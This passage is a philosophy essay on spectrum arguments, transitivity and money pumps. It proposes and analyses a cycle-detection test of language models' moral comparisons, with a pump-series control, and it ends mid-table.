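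### A slight difference that no duration outweighs

Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, also restates the spectrum argument without assuming transitivity, but does so without relying on "good" or "bad". Each step in the spectrum rests on the principle that a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts sufficiently longer. Pummer adds a companion principle that compares both pains with a third, two years of torture. If some duration of pain at one intensity is worse than the torture, then some longer duration of slightly milder pain is also worse than the torture.

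Three years of torture is worse than two. By the companion principle, some duration of slightly milder pain is also worse than two years of torture, and so is some duration of pain slightly milder than that. If we keep applying the principle, we conclude that some duration of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. Every comparison is with the same two years, so the argument doesn't depend on transitivity.

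Anyone who denies that a hangnail could be that bad must therefore reject the companion principle. Suppose intensities run from 1 to 100, with torture at 100. Then at some point, say between 47 and 46, a long enough pain at 47 must be worse than two years of torture, while even a trillion years at 46 would not be. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity to intensity. It is an especially odd view for someone who also holds that extra duration can always outweigh a one-point difference when the two pains are compared directly.

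Pummer responds to the obvious objection that the companion principle is just transitivity restated by pointing out that it covers only special cases, where two pains differ slightly in intensity and greatly in duration. Its appeal also has a different source, the idea that like cases should be treated alike. Someone who accepts the Essentially Comparative View could object that duration matters when comparing the two pains with each other but not when comparing either with torture. Pummer answers that Temkin finds this view plausible and still finds transitivity appealing, so he should find the companion principle appealing too. This is a good reply to Temkin, but it is weaker against someone who has already given up transitivity.

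The argument also does not apply to some cycles. Under the gradual rule from the previous section, which weighs points for intensity against points for duration, a century at intensity 4 is better than a year at intensity 10, but 4,000 years at intensity 4 is worse. The rule produces cycles even though enough duration can outweigh any difference in intensity.

Pummer suggests a stricter principle for cases like this. If doubling the duration outweighs a slight drop in intensity between neighbours, it should also outweigh that drop when both are compared with a third pain. The gradual rule violates the equivalent principle for its own increases in duration, but this is much less odd than a one-point difference that a trillion years can't outweigh. Pummer's case is therefore strongest against people who say that *no* duration of a hangnail could be worse than torture. He concludes that the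 spectrum gives only a weak reason to doubt transitivity.

### How the chain can break without a sharp boundary

If transitivity holds and the torture is worse than the hangnail, at least one step in the spectrum doesn't make things worse. It seems absurd to single out any particular step. Thomas (2021) argues in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* that nobody has to, and uses a series of pleasures to show how.

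Thomas defines an artificial relation, "outdoes". One pleasure outdoes another if it contains at least as much ecstatic time and its total intensity, summed over its duration, is greater. This relation is transitive. Now take a series of pleasures that starts with ecstasy and ends with something barely noticeable, each slightly less intense than the one before and twice as long. Each pleasure seems to outdo the one before, because such a small drop in intensity surely can't make an ecstatic pleasure non-ecstatic. But the last pleasure doesn't outdo the first, because it contains no ecstatic time.

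The explanation is that "ecstatic" is vague. According to supervaluationism, a popular theory of vagueness, a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings. A claim is true if it holds on all of them, false if it holds on none, and indeterminate otherwise. Suppose there are 101 pleasures, P0 to P100, and 100 acceptable places to draw the line between ecstatic and not ecstatic, one between each pleasure and the next.

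| Claim | Number of the 100 boundaries on which it holds |
|---|---|
| P1 outdoes P0 | 99 |
| P51 outdoes P50 | 99 |
| P100 outdoes P99 | 99 |
| P50 outdoes P0 | 50 |
| P100 outdoes P0 | 0 |
| Every pleasure from P1 to P100 outdoes the one before | 0 |

Wherever the boundary lies, exactly one step fails, so it is false that every pleasure is better than the one before. Yet no particular step is false, because each holds on 99 of the 100 possible boundaries. Thomas suggests that people accept every step because nearly true claims are hard to tell from true ones. An argument can safely use one or two nearly true claims, but not a hundred.

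Parfit and Rachels objected that a sorites relies on steps that make no difference, whereas each step in a spectrum is supposed to be an improvement. But each step in the "outdoes" series also seems to be an improvement, and the mistake there clearly comes from vagueness.

Temkin's subtler objection is that a series from tall people to short ones moves towards shortness, while a series of better and better pleasures seems to move away from a pleasure worse than P0. Thomas replies that the series of pleasures does move in the right direction in the sense that matters, because the number of boundaries on which a pleasure outdoes P0 falls steadily from 99 to none.

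Thomas also shows that every spectrum argument contains an argument with the form of a sorites. An intensity is "super" if, for any pleasure at the top intensity, some pleasure at that intensity is better. The second intensity in the series seems to be super, and if one intensity is super, the next seems to be super too. So a barely noticeable intensity must be super, which is hard to accept.

None of this proves that "better than" is vague in the way the argument requires. Thomas claims only that no general feature of spectrum arguments rules out vagueness as the explanation, not that "better than" means "outdoes". *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* raises a doubt about earlier versions of the view, which relied on the vagueness of words such as "awful". Two pains might both be borderline cases of awfulness while one is definitely worse than the other, so the comparison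 itself has to be vague. That is plausible, since it may be vague how much intensity counts against duration, but people who compare one year of agony with two years of slightly milder agony seldom feel they are judging a borderline case.

### Pains that cannot be ranked

Some comparisons may have no answer, rather than a vague one. Handfield develops this idea in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* with a series of 12 pains that runs from a month of excruciating torture, through food poisoning, flu, migraine and a sprained ankle, to many years of a mosquito bite. He imagines someone who usually prefers the shorter, more intense pain to the longer, milder one next to it, but can't decide between the flu and the migraine. The person keeps whichever they already have, even when offered a small bonus to switch. The same happens at one other step.

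There have to be two such gaps. Suppose the flu and the migraine were the only pair the person couldn't rank. The migraine is better than the sprained ankle, which is better than the bee sting, which is better than the mosquito bite. The mosquito bite is better than the torture, which is better than the next pain, and so on down to the flu. By transitivity, the migraine is better than the flu after all. A second gap breaks this chain. The 12 pains then form two ranked groups, and nothing is better than the best pain in either group.

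Temkin could divide the series into much finer steps, each of which would seem clearly to make things worse. Handfield replies that he can't say where the pains stop being comparable, but that Temkin likewise can't name three pains in the series that violate transitivity. Handfield considers the general principle about neighbouring pains the least secure premise, because it makes a claim about every such pair in the series, while the comparison of torture with a mosquito bite involves only one stark contrast.

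Nebel doubts that this response works for his mixed lives. Neighbouring lives are so alike that they must be comparable, even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Some philosophers call this relation parity. But a bad life is surely worse than any comparable life that isn't bad. So any life that is worse than a bad life or on a par with it must also be bad. Since A is bad, B must be bad, and so on down to Z, which seemed good.

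Parity also doesn't explain why every step *seems* to make things better or worse. Thomas suggests combining parity with vagueness, so that a pleasure may in fact be on a par with the one before it even though it is nearly true that it is better. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) instead suggest that, in the series of populations that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, some populations are only "almost better" than the ones before them, and "almost better" isn't transitive. They compare the result to Condorcet's paradox.

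Philosophers disagree about whether vagueness and incomparability are separate explanations. Broome holds that vagueness in comparisons rules out incommensurability, and Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of incommensurability's puzzling features. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, challenges Broome with a formal model that allows both.

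### Reasons to distrust the intuitions

Nobody can picture 33 million years. People who try may imagine something closer to a few centuries, and so underestimate how bad a hangnail lasting that long would be. Pummer names Broome and Huemer among those who distrust intuitions about very large numbers for reasons like this. Huemer (2008, *In defence of repugnance*) accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. He argues that several influences may distort the intuition against it, and that theories designed to avoid it have consequences even harder to believe.

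Others defend the intuitions. In *Against Large Number Scepticism* (2022), Mogensen considers evidence that people become less sensitive to additional deaths as the death toll rises, but finds the case for scepticism unconvincing. Pummer argues in an earlier paper, *Intuitions about large number cases*, that the intuition about torture and hangnails has decent support that doesn't depend on grasping very large numbers.

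Some spectrum arguments don't rely on large numbers. In *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, Horta (2014) describes a series of options that starts with a month of very mild pain, continues with three weeks of moderate pain, then two weeks of much worse pain, and ends with one second of excruciating pain. Each option seems worse than the one before, yet many people would choose the final second over the first month, though Horta suspects that some would change their minds on reflection. Doubts about enormous durations don't apply, because nothing in the series lasts longer than a month.

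One can also distrust the judgements about neighbours, a view that Pummer attributes to Alex Voorhoeve. These judgements could go wrong if people follow the threshold rule that Tversky studied. If people ignore small differences in intensity whenever the durations differ greatly, then over 25 steps they ignore the entire difference between torture and a hangnail. The same explanation would apply to Horta's short series if people ignore small differences in duration instead. But this shows only that the judgements could be wrong, and people can at least imagine comparing neighbours.

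Horta argues that most people's judgements about the spectrum are inconsistent with their belief in transitivity, so he doubts that such intuitions track a moral reality independent of anyone's preferences.

He adds that giving up transitivity doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone has to pick one pain from the whole series. Every option is worse than some other, so the cycle gives no basis for choosing. If they compromise on one in the middle, such as M, they have to hold that M is better than both L and N, but the reasons for thinking M better than N seem to support equally that L is better than M.

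Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, denies that the two principles behind the judgements contradict each other. One favours the shorter pain and applies only when the intensities are close, while the other favours the milder pain and applies only when they are far apart, so the two never apply to the same comparison. John can love Mary, and Mary can love Tim, without John loving Tim, because love isn't transitive. Similarly, the judgements about pain conflict only if "better than" is transitive. Temkin also largely agrees that rejecting transitivity wouldn't help anyone choose, but replies that a view can be unhelpful and still be true.

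Temkin is right on both points, but his reply doesn't remove the inconsistency for people who find transitivity compelling, including Temkin himself. They still have to reject something they believe, and the inconsistency doesn't show which belief is false.

### Transitivity as part of the meaning of "better"

Broome holds that all comparatives are transitive as a matter of logic, so "better than" is transitive for the same reason as "taller than". On this view, someone who says that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A has contradicted themselves, whatever their intuitions about pain.

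Temkin accepts that one sense of "better than" may be transitive by definition, but he thinks another important relation, having most reason to prefer one outcome to another, might not be. Nebel replies that the spectrum argument uses the ordinary phrase "better than", so its defenders must explain what the phrase means if linguists are wrong about it. This is a fair demand, but meeting it would only reword the original question. If people had most reason to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, restricting "better than" to transitive relations wouldn't help them choose.

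A related strategy, which Broome has also used, is to describe the options in more detail. Keeping a spare ticket when the alternative is to throw it away differs from keeping it when a friend wants it. An apparent cycle may result from treating two different options as one.

Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, attributes a version of this proposal to Voorhoeve, who includes the available alternatives in the description of each option. In the mere addition paradox, Temkin suggests that A is better than B, that B is better than A+, and that A+ could be better than A in some versions. Each judgement assumes that only two outcomes are available. The more detailed descriptions turn three outcomes into six:

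| Available outcomes | Judgement |
|---|---|
| A and B | A-when-B-is-available is better than B-when-A-is-available |
| B and A+ | B-when-A+-is-available is better than A+-when-B-is-available |
| A+ and A | A+-when-A-is-available is better than A-when-A+-is-available |

No option appears twice, so there is no cycle.

Handfield prefers to keep the three outcomes and make betterness relative to the set of available alternatives. "Better than" can then be transitive within any one set, even if rankings differ between sets. Temkin objects to approaches like these because they prevent useful inferences. A person who learns that apples are better than bananas, and bananas better than carrots, can't conclude that apples are better than carrots when the choice is between those two.

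Handfield thinks Temkin overrates this benefit. He argues that, for guiding a decision, it matters more that at least one of the available options is not worse than any other. He adds that if the value of outcomes shifts as much as Temkin suggests, inferences from one set of alternatives to another may be unsafe anyway. A could be better than B when those are the only two options, but worse than B once A+ is also available.

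This approach works well for mere addition, where inequality may be bad because an equal alternative is available. It is less convincing for the pain spectrum. If all 26 lives are available at once, each still seems worse than the one before, and Z still seems better than A. Every comparison now has the same set of alternatives, so describing that set in more detail doesn't distinguish the options. Preserving transitivity here requires rejecting one of the judgements.

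### The money pump

Another argument for transitivity tries to show that anyone who acts on a cycle will lose money. Take the three pains from the previous section: a year of intense pain (X), ten years of milder pain (Y) and a century of pain that is milder still (Z). Suppose X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X, and that each improvement is worth more than a dollar. Someone who is due to suffer Z gets three offers, each with a fee of $1:

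| Offer | Reason to accept | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Z for Y | Y is better than Z | $1 |
| Exchange Y for X | X is better than Y | $2 |
| Exchange X for Z | Z is better than X | $3 |

The person ends up with Z again but has lost $3. The trader can repeat the offers, so the person can lose any amount of money this way. On this argument, paying to end up with what one already had is irrational, so at least one of the three judgements must be mistaken.

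The argument assumes that a rational person takes the better of the two options at each moment, whatever comes next. Temkin rejects this assumption because such a person would never make a short-term sacrifice for a long-term gain.

Looking ahead does help with these three offers if the trader leaves after any refusal. The person knows that they would accept the third offer, so at the second they are choosing between keeping Y, having paid $1, and ending up with Z, having paid $3. They would keep Y. At the first offer, they therefore expect to end up with Y for $1, which they prefer to Z for nothing. They accept the first offer and refuse the second, so the $1 they pay gets them something they prefer.

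As *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* notes, however, Rabinowicz has shown that looking ahead doesn't always protect someone with cyclic preferences. One way to exploit such a person is to keep making offers after a refusal. Suppose there are three rounds, and in each the trader offers whatever is better than the person's current pain. The person reasons backwards:

- In the third round, they will accept whatever the offer is, because nothing comes after it.
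- In the second round, if they hold Y, refusing leads to X in the third round, and accepting leads to X now and Z in the third round. Z is better than X, so they will accept.
- In the first round, accepting therefore leads to Z for $3. Refusing leaves them with Z, which they will exchange for Y and then X, for $2. Z is better than X by more than a dollar, so they accept.

The person foresees everything and still pays $3 to end up where they started.

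They could instead decide in advance to refuse the last trade and stick to that plan. Rachels similarly holds that a rational person wouldn't throw money away, so they wouldn't always act on what is better. Rabinowicz agrees that a firm plan can work under certain conditions but doubts that it is rational to follow a plan when a better option is available. Handfield objects that Rachels and Temkin give no general rule for when to stop.

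Handfield then considers a case without trading, in which someone can choose any of the 12 pains for free. Betterness among the pains forms a cycle, so every option is worse than some other option. If the person concludes that all the options are equally acceptable, they may pick the month of excruciating torture at random. This problem is more serious than losing a few dollars, because no plan about future trades can solve it.

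Even so, both arguments are about choice. They show that cyclic values would make it hard to act sensibly, which is a reason to want values without cycles. Concluding that betterness is transitive requires the further premise that a rational person always chooses the better option. Rachels explicitly rejects both that premise and transitivity.

Avoiding a money pump also doesn't require full transitivity. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, but X and Z are incomparable, transitivity fails but there is no cycle of improvements for a trader to exploit. Someone who readily swaps incomparable options can still end up worse off, for example by trading a migraine for flu and then the flu for a longer illness that is worse than the migraine. Handfield recommends giving up what one has only for something strictly better, a rule the economist Michael Mandler has studied. A person who follows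 it would refuse to swap the migraine for flu.

### What each reply costs

The simplest way to keep transitivity is to accept that a long enough hangnail is worse than a year of torture. Someone who believes this should choose the torture if those are the only options. If they reason the same way about populations, they should also accept the Repugnant Conclusion, as Huemer does.

The alternative is to deny that a slightly milder pain is always worse if it lasts long enough. One way is to hold that extra duration matters less and less, so that the badness of a pain approaches a limit however long it lasts. Pummer shows where this leads with two gambles on a fair coin:

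| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Immediate death | A very long period of pain, then death |
| Gamble 2 | A candy bar, then death | A vastly longer period of the same pain, then death |

If the pain in the first gamble is already close to the limit, the extra pain in the second counts for almost nothing. The second gamble is then better because it offers a chance of a candy bar, a conclusion few people would accept.

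Another way to keep transitivity is to accept hypersensitivity, which means that at some point no increase in duration can make up for a slight drop in intensity. The vagueness view makes this easier to accept, because nobody has to say where that point is. But if no hangnail pain, however long, can be worse than torture, every acceptable way of making "better than" precise still includes such a point. The vagueness view therefore won't satisfy someone who finds hypersensitivity absurd wherever it occurs.

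Incomparability has a similar drawback. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, argue that blocking the usual spectrum argument requires "radical" incommensurability or indeterminacy. If every pain had a slightly milder counterpart that was worse when it lasted long enough, a chain of worse and worse outcomes would run from torture to a hangnail. So for some pain, no duration of the next milder pain can be definitely worse, even though the two feel almost the same. Handfield's own series avoids this by comparing torture with a fixed number of years of a mosquito bite, which leaves open whether a longer bite would be worse. But under his rule for choosing between incomparable options, two people with exactly the same values can end up with different pains because they started with different ones.

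Nebel's and Pummer's arguments give reasons to think that at least one of the spectrum judgements is false, but someone who accepts them still has to decide which one. The same is true of relying on the meaning of "better". Describing options by their alternatives has a different drawback, which is that we can no longer carry a ranking from one set of alternatives to another.

One can also give up transitivity but keep the ban on cycles. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encoded the Repugnant Conclusion for a computer theorem prover and found that weakening transitivity to this ban was enough to escape the paradox. In the pain spectrum, this would let someone hold that every step makes things worse without concluding that Z is worse than A. But they would also have to deny that Z is *better* than A, so they could no longer say that a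 hangnail is better than a year of torture.

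## What existing tests would miss, and how to test a model on a spectrum

A language model that compares the lives in the pain spectrum might accept one of these drawbacks to keep its answers transitive. Or it might answer as many people do, judging each step worse than the one before but the final hangnail better than torture. Existing transitivity tests are unlikely to show which it does, because a cycle through a long series can barely change the overall cycle rate.

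### How a full cycle can hide in a low cycle rate

If every pair has a strict winner, the items in any cycle include at least one cyclic triad. When X, Y and Z are consecutive in a longer cycle, with X beating Y and Y beating Z, either Z beats X, which completes a triad, or X beats Z, and dropping Y leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually produces a triad.

A spectrum cycle will therefore always show up in a complete triad count, but cyclic triads may be a tiny share of the total. Suppose there are 100 cases, and every later case beats every earlier one, except that the first beats the last. The cycle runs through all 100 cases, but the only cyclic triads are those that contain both the first case and the last. There are 98 of these, one for each case in between, out of 161,700 triads, or about 0.06%.

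This is far below the rate of just under 1% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for the largest models. An evaluator who sampled 1,000 of the triads at random would have a 55% chance of missing all 98. Random errors could also obscure them, because a model with a perfectly transitive ranking that erred on one answer in a thousand would produce about 162 cyclic triads on average.

Adaptive selection of pairs makes the problem worse. Mazeika's procedure favours pairs with similar fitted utilities, and a ranking fitted to this series would put the first and last cases at opposite ends, so the procedure would rarely select the one pair that completes the cycle.

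The count rises if the model also reverses its judgement on other distant pairs. In this table, the later case wins if the two cases are fewer than a certain number of places apart, and the earlier case wins otherwise.

| Gap at which the earlier case starts to win | Reversed pairs (of 4,950) | Cyclic triads | Share of all triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 places | 1 | 98 | 0.06% |
| 95 places | 15 | 1,390 | 0.9% |
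| 90 places | 55 | 4,730 | 2.9% |
| 75 places | 325 | 21,450 | 13.3% |
| 50 places | 1,275 | 41,650 | 25.8% |
| 10 places | 4,095 | 3,930 | 2.4% |

The rate peaks when the reversal starts halfway along the series, at slightly more than coin flips would produce. It then falls, because a model that reverses nearly every pair has nearly adopted the opposite ranking. A rate of 2% or 3% could therefore mean that the model treats only the extremes differently, or only close neighbours. The evaluator can distinguish these cases only by reporting the answers separately for each gap.

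### What researchers have asked models so far

No published study appears to have had a language model compare the cases in a spectrum argument or in a population-ethics series such as the one that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, though a few experiments come close. Parent and Benzmüller's work on the Repugnant Conclusion used a theorem prover, which checks what follows from given axioms.

The closest existing test to a spectrum is by Ajayi and colleagues, who built 100 ladders of seven statements each. Each ladder varies a single property, so every step is a plain improvement, whereas a spectrum needs one property to improve as another worsens. The team also excluded 92 outcomes that it could strengthen only by increasing their quantity, which is one of the two dimensions in most spectrum arguments.

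Their results are a warning for anyone designing a spectrum test, because a model can order the steps of a ladder well in direct comparisons and still treat them inconsistently when comparing them with something else. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time on average. When they compared each step with a fixed statement from outside the ladder, only 59.5% of the resulting series rose or stayed level throughout.

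Song and colleagues did use series with two opposing dimensions when they tested Llama models on gambles. One of Tversky's sets runs from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. These are not moral choices, and with only five gambles, the first and last are still fairly similar. The team also tested for transitivity in general, not for the particular cycle Tversky predicted.

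*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) looked for the point at which a growing penalty changes a model's choice. Eight models played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion or reduced computing power, at a level from 0 to 10. A sixth version offered free time for picking 2. Of the 48 combinations of model and version, 15 had a switching point within the range and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. A spectrum test could estimate switching points in a similar way. But these models never compared one level of a penalty with another, so their answers could not have formed a cycle along the series.

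Most other moral tests use unrelated questions. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) used classic dilemmas such as the trolley problem. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models rate their agreement with utilitarian statements from 1 to 7. Ratings like these can't reveal a cycle, because numbers always form a ranking.

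### A series that would reveal the cycle

Nobody has yet tried the design proposed here. It uses 12 pains, each a little milder than the one before and twice as long. A factual control applies the same numbers to 12 water pumps.

| Case | Pain intensity out of 100, or litres per minute | Duration | Water pumped, compared with case 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 week | 1 |
| 2 | 92 | 2 weeks | 1.8 times |
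| 3 | 84 | 4 weeks | 3.4 times |
| … | 8 less each time | Twice as long each time | More each time |
| 11 | 20 | 1,024 weeks | 205 times |
| 12 | 12 | 2,048 weeks (39 years) | 246 times |

The first pain is a week of torture and the last is 39 years of something like an itchy mosquito bite. Every duration fits within a human life, so durations of millions of years could not explain a cycle. The evaluator should write new descriptions instead of copying Rachels or Temkin, because a model's training data probably includes discussions of their examples, and the model might repeat a familiar answer.

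Twelve cases form only 66 pairs, so the evaluator can ask about all of them. In a much longer series, it would be enough to ask about every neighbouring pair, the pair formed by the two ends, and a sample of pairs at each of several distances in between. The evaluator should ask which pain is worse for the person who suffers it, all things considered, rather than which one the model prefers.

Each pair should appear in both orders and in several wordings, with random labels, as in the experiment by Chawla and colleagues. Some wordings could give the intensity as a number and others in words. With four wordings, collecting ten answers for each pair in each order and wording would take 5,280 queries, a small fraction of what a full comparison of 500 outcomes requires.

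The wordings matter because they can greatly change the point at which a model switches. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided whether to put up with an inconvenience for amounts between €0.10 and €1,000. Mixtral had been willing to accept €1 to €10, but it refused anything under €1,000 when the prompt was in Dutch or Chinese. If a model's switching point on the pain series moved that much between wordings, the evaluator could not attribute it to a settled view about intensity and duration.

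The evaluator would also ask the model to compare each of the 12 pains with one fixed pain outside the spectrum, such as two weeks of torture. This would test for the hypersensitivity that Pummer describes, where one pain could be worse than the torture if it lasted long enough but a slightly milder one never could. The evaluator would have to vary the duration at each intensity, because a pain that isn't worse than the torture at one duration might be worse at a longer one.

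### Letting the model decline a comparison

Besides choosing one of the two pains, the model should be able to answer "equally bad" or "cannot compare". *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) explains why these two answers are different. Someone who must choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers may have powerful reasons on both sides, while someone who must choose between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag has no real reason to save either.

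The extra answers are especially important for a spectrum, because a forced choice could create the cycle that the evaluator is looking for. Suppose a model can compare neighbouring pains but not distant ones. If it has to compare distant ones anyway, it might always call the more intense pain worse. It would then answer every time that each pain is worse than the one before and that the first is worse than the last, even though it has no view on how those two compare. Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolve their indecision by similar fixed, biased or random rules, and a learner that assumed decisive answers became less accurate, sometimes by a lot. The evaluator should therefore run the test both with and without the extra answers.

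The test needs two separate labels. Mahajan and colleagues offered "Equal" and "Depends" in concrete dilemmas, but they defined "Depends" as "It depends / cannot decide". A model might choose "Depends" because the description leaves something out, rather than because it finds two fully described pains incomparable.

Offering the answers doesn't ensure that models use them sensibly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models choosing between patients hardly ever took the option of flipping a coin. Other models decline to answer too readily. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Wang gave four models partial information about a person's preferences and asked whether that person preferred one item to another. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize questions that the information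 didn't settle. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tended to pick that option even when the answer followed from the information.

Two checks would help to interpret the neutral answers. The first is to include some pairs in which one pain is both more intense and longer than the other. A model that declines to compare these is overusing the neutral option. The second is to make one pain slightly less bad, which is how *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) separates indifference from incommensurability. Making one pain a day shorter should break a tie, but it usually shouldn't settle a comparison that the model can't make.

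### What each explanation predicts

The answers should look different depending on what causes the cycles:

| Explanation | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Cycles scattered along the series, running in both directions, and fewer as the number of answers grows |
| Position effect | Choices that flip when the two pains swap places, and cycles that mostly disappear after averaging |
| Spectrum cycle | The later pain is worse up to a certain gap and the earlier pain is worse beyond it, in both orders and all wordings |
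| Incomparability | "Cannot compare" for distant pairs, even after a small improvement to one pain |
| Trouble with the numbers | The same pattern for the pumps as for the pains |

The switch in a spectrum cycle should also depend on the pains, not on how many steps the evaluator puts between them. If a model switches at a gap of five steps, or 40 points of intensity, it should switch at a gap of about ten steps when the same range is divided into steps half as large.

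A mixture of orderings is harder to rule out. If a model switched between a ranking by total pain and a ranking by intensity alone, there would be no majority cycle, because the later pain would win equally often at every gap. But a model could also behave as Thomas's account of vagueness suggests. Suppose it draws a boundary at random between two neighbouring pains, judges everything above the boundary worse than everything below it, and otherwise judges the longer pain worse. Each of the 11 possible boundaries gives a transitive ranking. For two pains g places apart, g of those boundaries fall between them, so the probability that the model judges the later one worse is

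1 − g/11

That is 91% for neighbours, 55% at a gap of five, 45% at a gap of six and 0% for the two ends. The majority choices therefore switch at the same distance along the spectrum, as in a spectrum cycle. They contain 70 cyclic triads out of 220, the most possible with 12 options, even though every underlying ranking is transitive.

How often the model makes each choice can distinguish the two. The random boundary, like any mixture of orderings, can't raise the average probability of the three choices in a cyclic triad above two-thirds. A model that made each choice 95% of the time would be well over that limit.

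The evaluator should run this check on triads rather than on the full circle of 12 choices. A single ranking can agree with all but one of those choices, so a mixture of rankings can match them with an average probability as high as 11/12, or about 92%.

### The same series with a right answer

In the pump series, the model has to say which of two pumps moves more water. The later pump always does, so every cycle contains a mistake. If a model says that pump 1 moves more water than pump 12, and also that a week of torture is worse than 39 years of itching, it may be neglecting duration in both series. If it orders the pumps correctly and produces a stable cycle only for the pains, poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the cycle.

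The control has to be about as difficult as the moral series. If the prompt gives each pump's flow and time, a model that reasons before answering can multiply them and would probably get every pump right. Describing the pumps in words, from a fire hose to a dripping tap, would make the control more like a series of pains described in words. The evaluator could also bring the pumps' totals closer together until the model is about as decisive on neighbouring pumps as on neighbouring pains. Models already make structured errors about city populations and half-lives, so a cycle among the pains would mean little without this comparison.

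## Whether a cycle should count against a model

A model might order the pumps correctly and still produce a stable cycle among the pains. The cycle would be a practical problem for anyone who needed the model to pick the least bad option, but it wouldn't prove that the model had failed to weigh intensity against duration, or that any of its answers was wrong.

### Whether weighing values requires a ranking

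Wasson and colleagues think that a model without a ranking can't be weighing moral values. Their argument has three steps:

- A morally competent decision-maker can weigh the values at stake in a decision.
- Someone who weighs them treats some options as worse than others, so a ranking can represent their choices.
- A ranking requires transitivity.

According to one argument, if a model's choices fit no ranking, "no attribution of moral weighing is warranted", whatever reasons the model gives. This argument does not depend on any assumption about how language models work.

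The second step is doubtful. Baumann describes someone who weighs two considerations in every choice and still ends up in a cycle. Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He likes each dish more than the cheaper ones. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him, but a difference of $4 does. Baumann puts numbers on the advantages:

| Fred's choice | Advantage in taste | Advantage in price | Total |
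|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred's preferences form a cycle. The cycle arises because two small price differences, worth 0.001 each, combine into a larger one worth 0.799. A doctor could face the same structure with three treatments, each of which helps the patient more than the last but exposes slightly more of their private records. Muñoz's values with several fixed dimensions can produce cycles in a similar way.

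Wasson's team describe the ability they are testing in two ways. The first is weighing the importance of the values at stake "in the current decision", which Fred does every time. The second is judging which options are more wrong than others. If that means placing them all on one scale, Fred can't do the equivalent for his lunches. Only the second ability requires a ranking, so a cycle is evidence against that ability but not the first.

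Baumann excuses some cycles, but he thinks rationality requires transitivity when only one consideration matters, or when every difference counts in proportion to its size. His example is Kurt, who cares only about taste but prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. Nothing explains Kurt's cycle, whereas Fred's comes from his attitude to money and so should disappear if all three dishes cost the same. An evaluator can look for a similar explanation of a model's cycle by changing one consideration at a time.

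Other studies test weighing more directly. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models to list the morally relevant features of 12 scenarios and divide 100 points of importance among them. The researchers then had 590 people compare the answers in pairs. The weightings from GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did significantly better than the best human ones collected, and those from the other three models did about as well as the human ones. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) also concludes that models have substantial moral knowledge, and that even some smaller ones reason well when researchers use a better method to elicit their answers. A model could do well on such tests and still choose in cycles, though the weights it states may not be the ones that guide its choices.

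Whether a cycle counts against a model also depends on its cause. Nokhiz and colleagues point out that stable preference orderings are central to consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, while duty-based ethics emphasizes universal principles and virtue ethics emphasizes integrity. All three assume that moral commitments don't vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations. A cycle that depends on which option comes first violates this assumption, so it counts against a model under all three. A stable cycle among fully described options conflicts only with the requirement that preferences form an ordering.

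Fred has no best lunch, because whichever one he picks, he likes another more. Baumann replies that Fred can't be at fault for failing to find a best option that doesn't exist. This is a fair defence of Fred, but for some jobs it is reasonable to demand that a model identify a best option. A commander who has to choose among three targets, for example, needs a model that can identify the least objectionable one.

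### Whether an observed cycle is probably an error

In the Overcoming Bias post *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that even if some moral truths are cyclic, error would still be the best explanation of any particular cycle in people's moral intuitions. He compares moral intuition to watching the sky. If one sky-watcher in a million reports an alien spaceship, and one in a billion really sees one, only one report in a thousand is genuine, and nobody could tell from the reports alone that any were. Moral intuitions are also noisy, since they vary with the person, the culture and the wording of the question. But they are mostly transitive, which suggests to Hanson that moral truth is too.

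Suppose an evaluator asks about 10,000 triads, of which 1% are truly cyclic, and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

- **Truly cyclic triads (100).** These appear cyclic if all three answers are right or all three are wrong. The chance is 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%, which gives 73 cycles.
- **Truly transitive triads (9,900).** These appear cyclic if the only wrong answer is the one comparing the top and bottom options, or if that answer is right and the other two are wrong. The chance is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.1² × 0.9 = 9%, which gives 891 cycles.

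Only 73 of the 964 observed cycles, or about 8%, are genuine. If each answer is wrong just 1% of the time, about half are. The result also depends heavily on how common true cycles are to begin with:

| Share of triads that are truly cyclic | Chance that an observed cycle is genuine, if 10% of answers are wrong | The same, if 1% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
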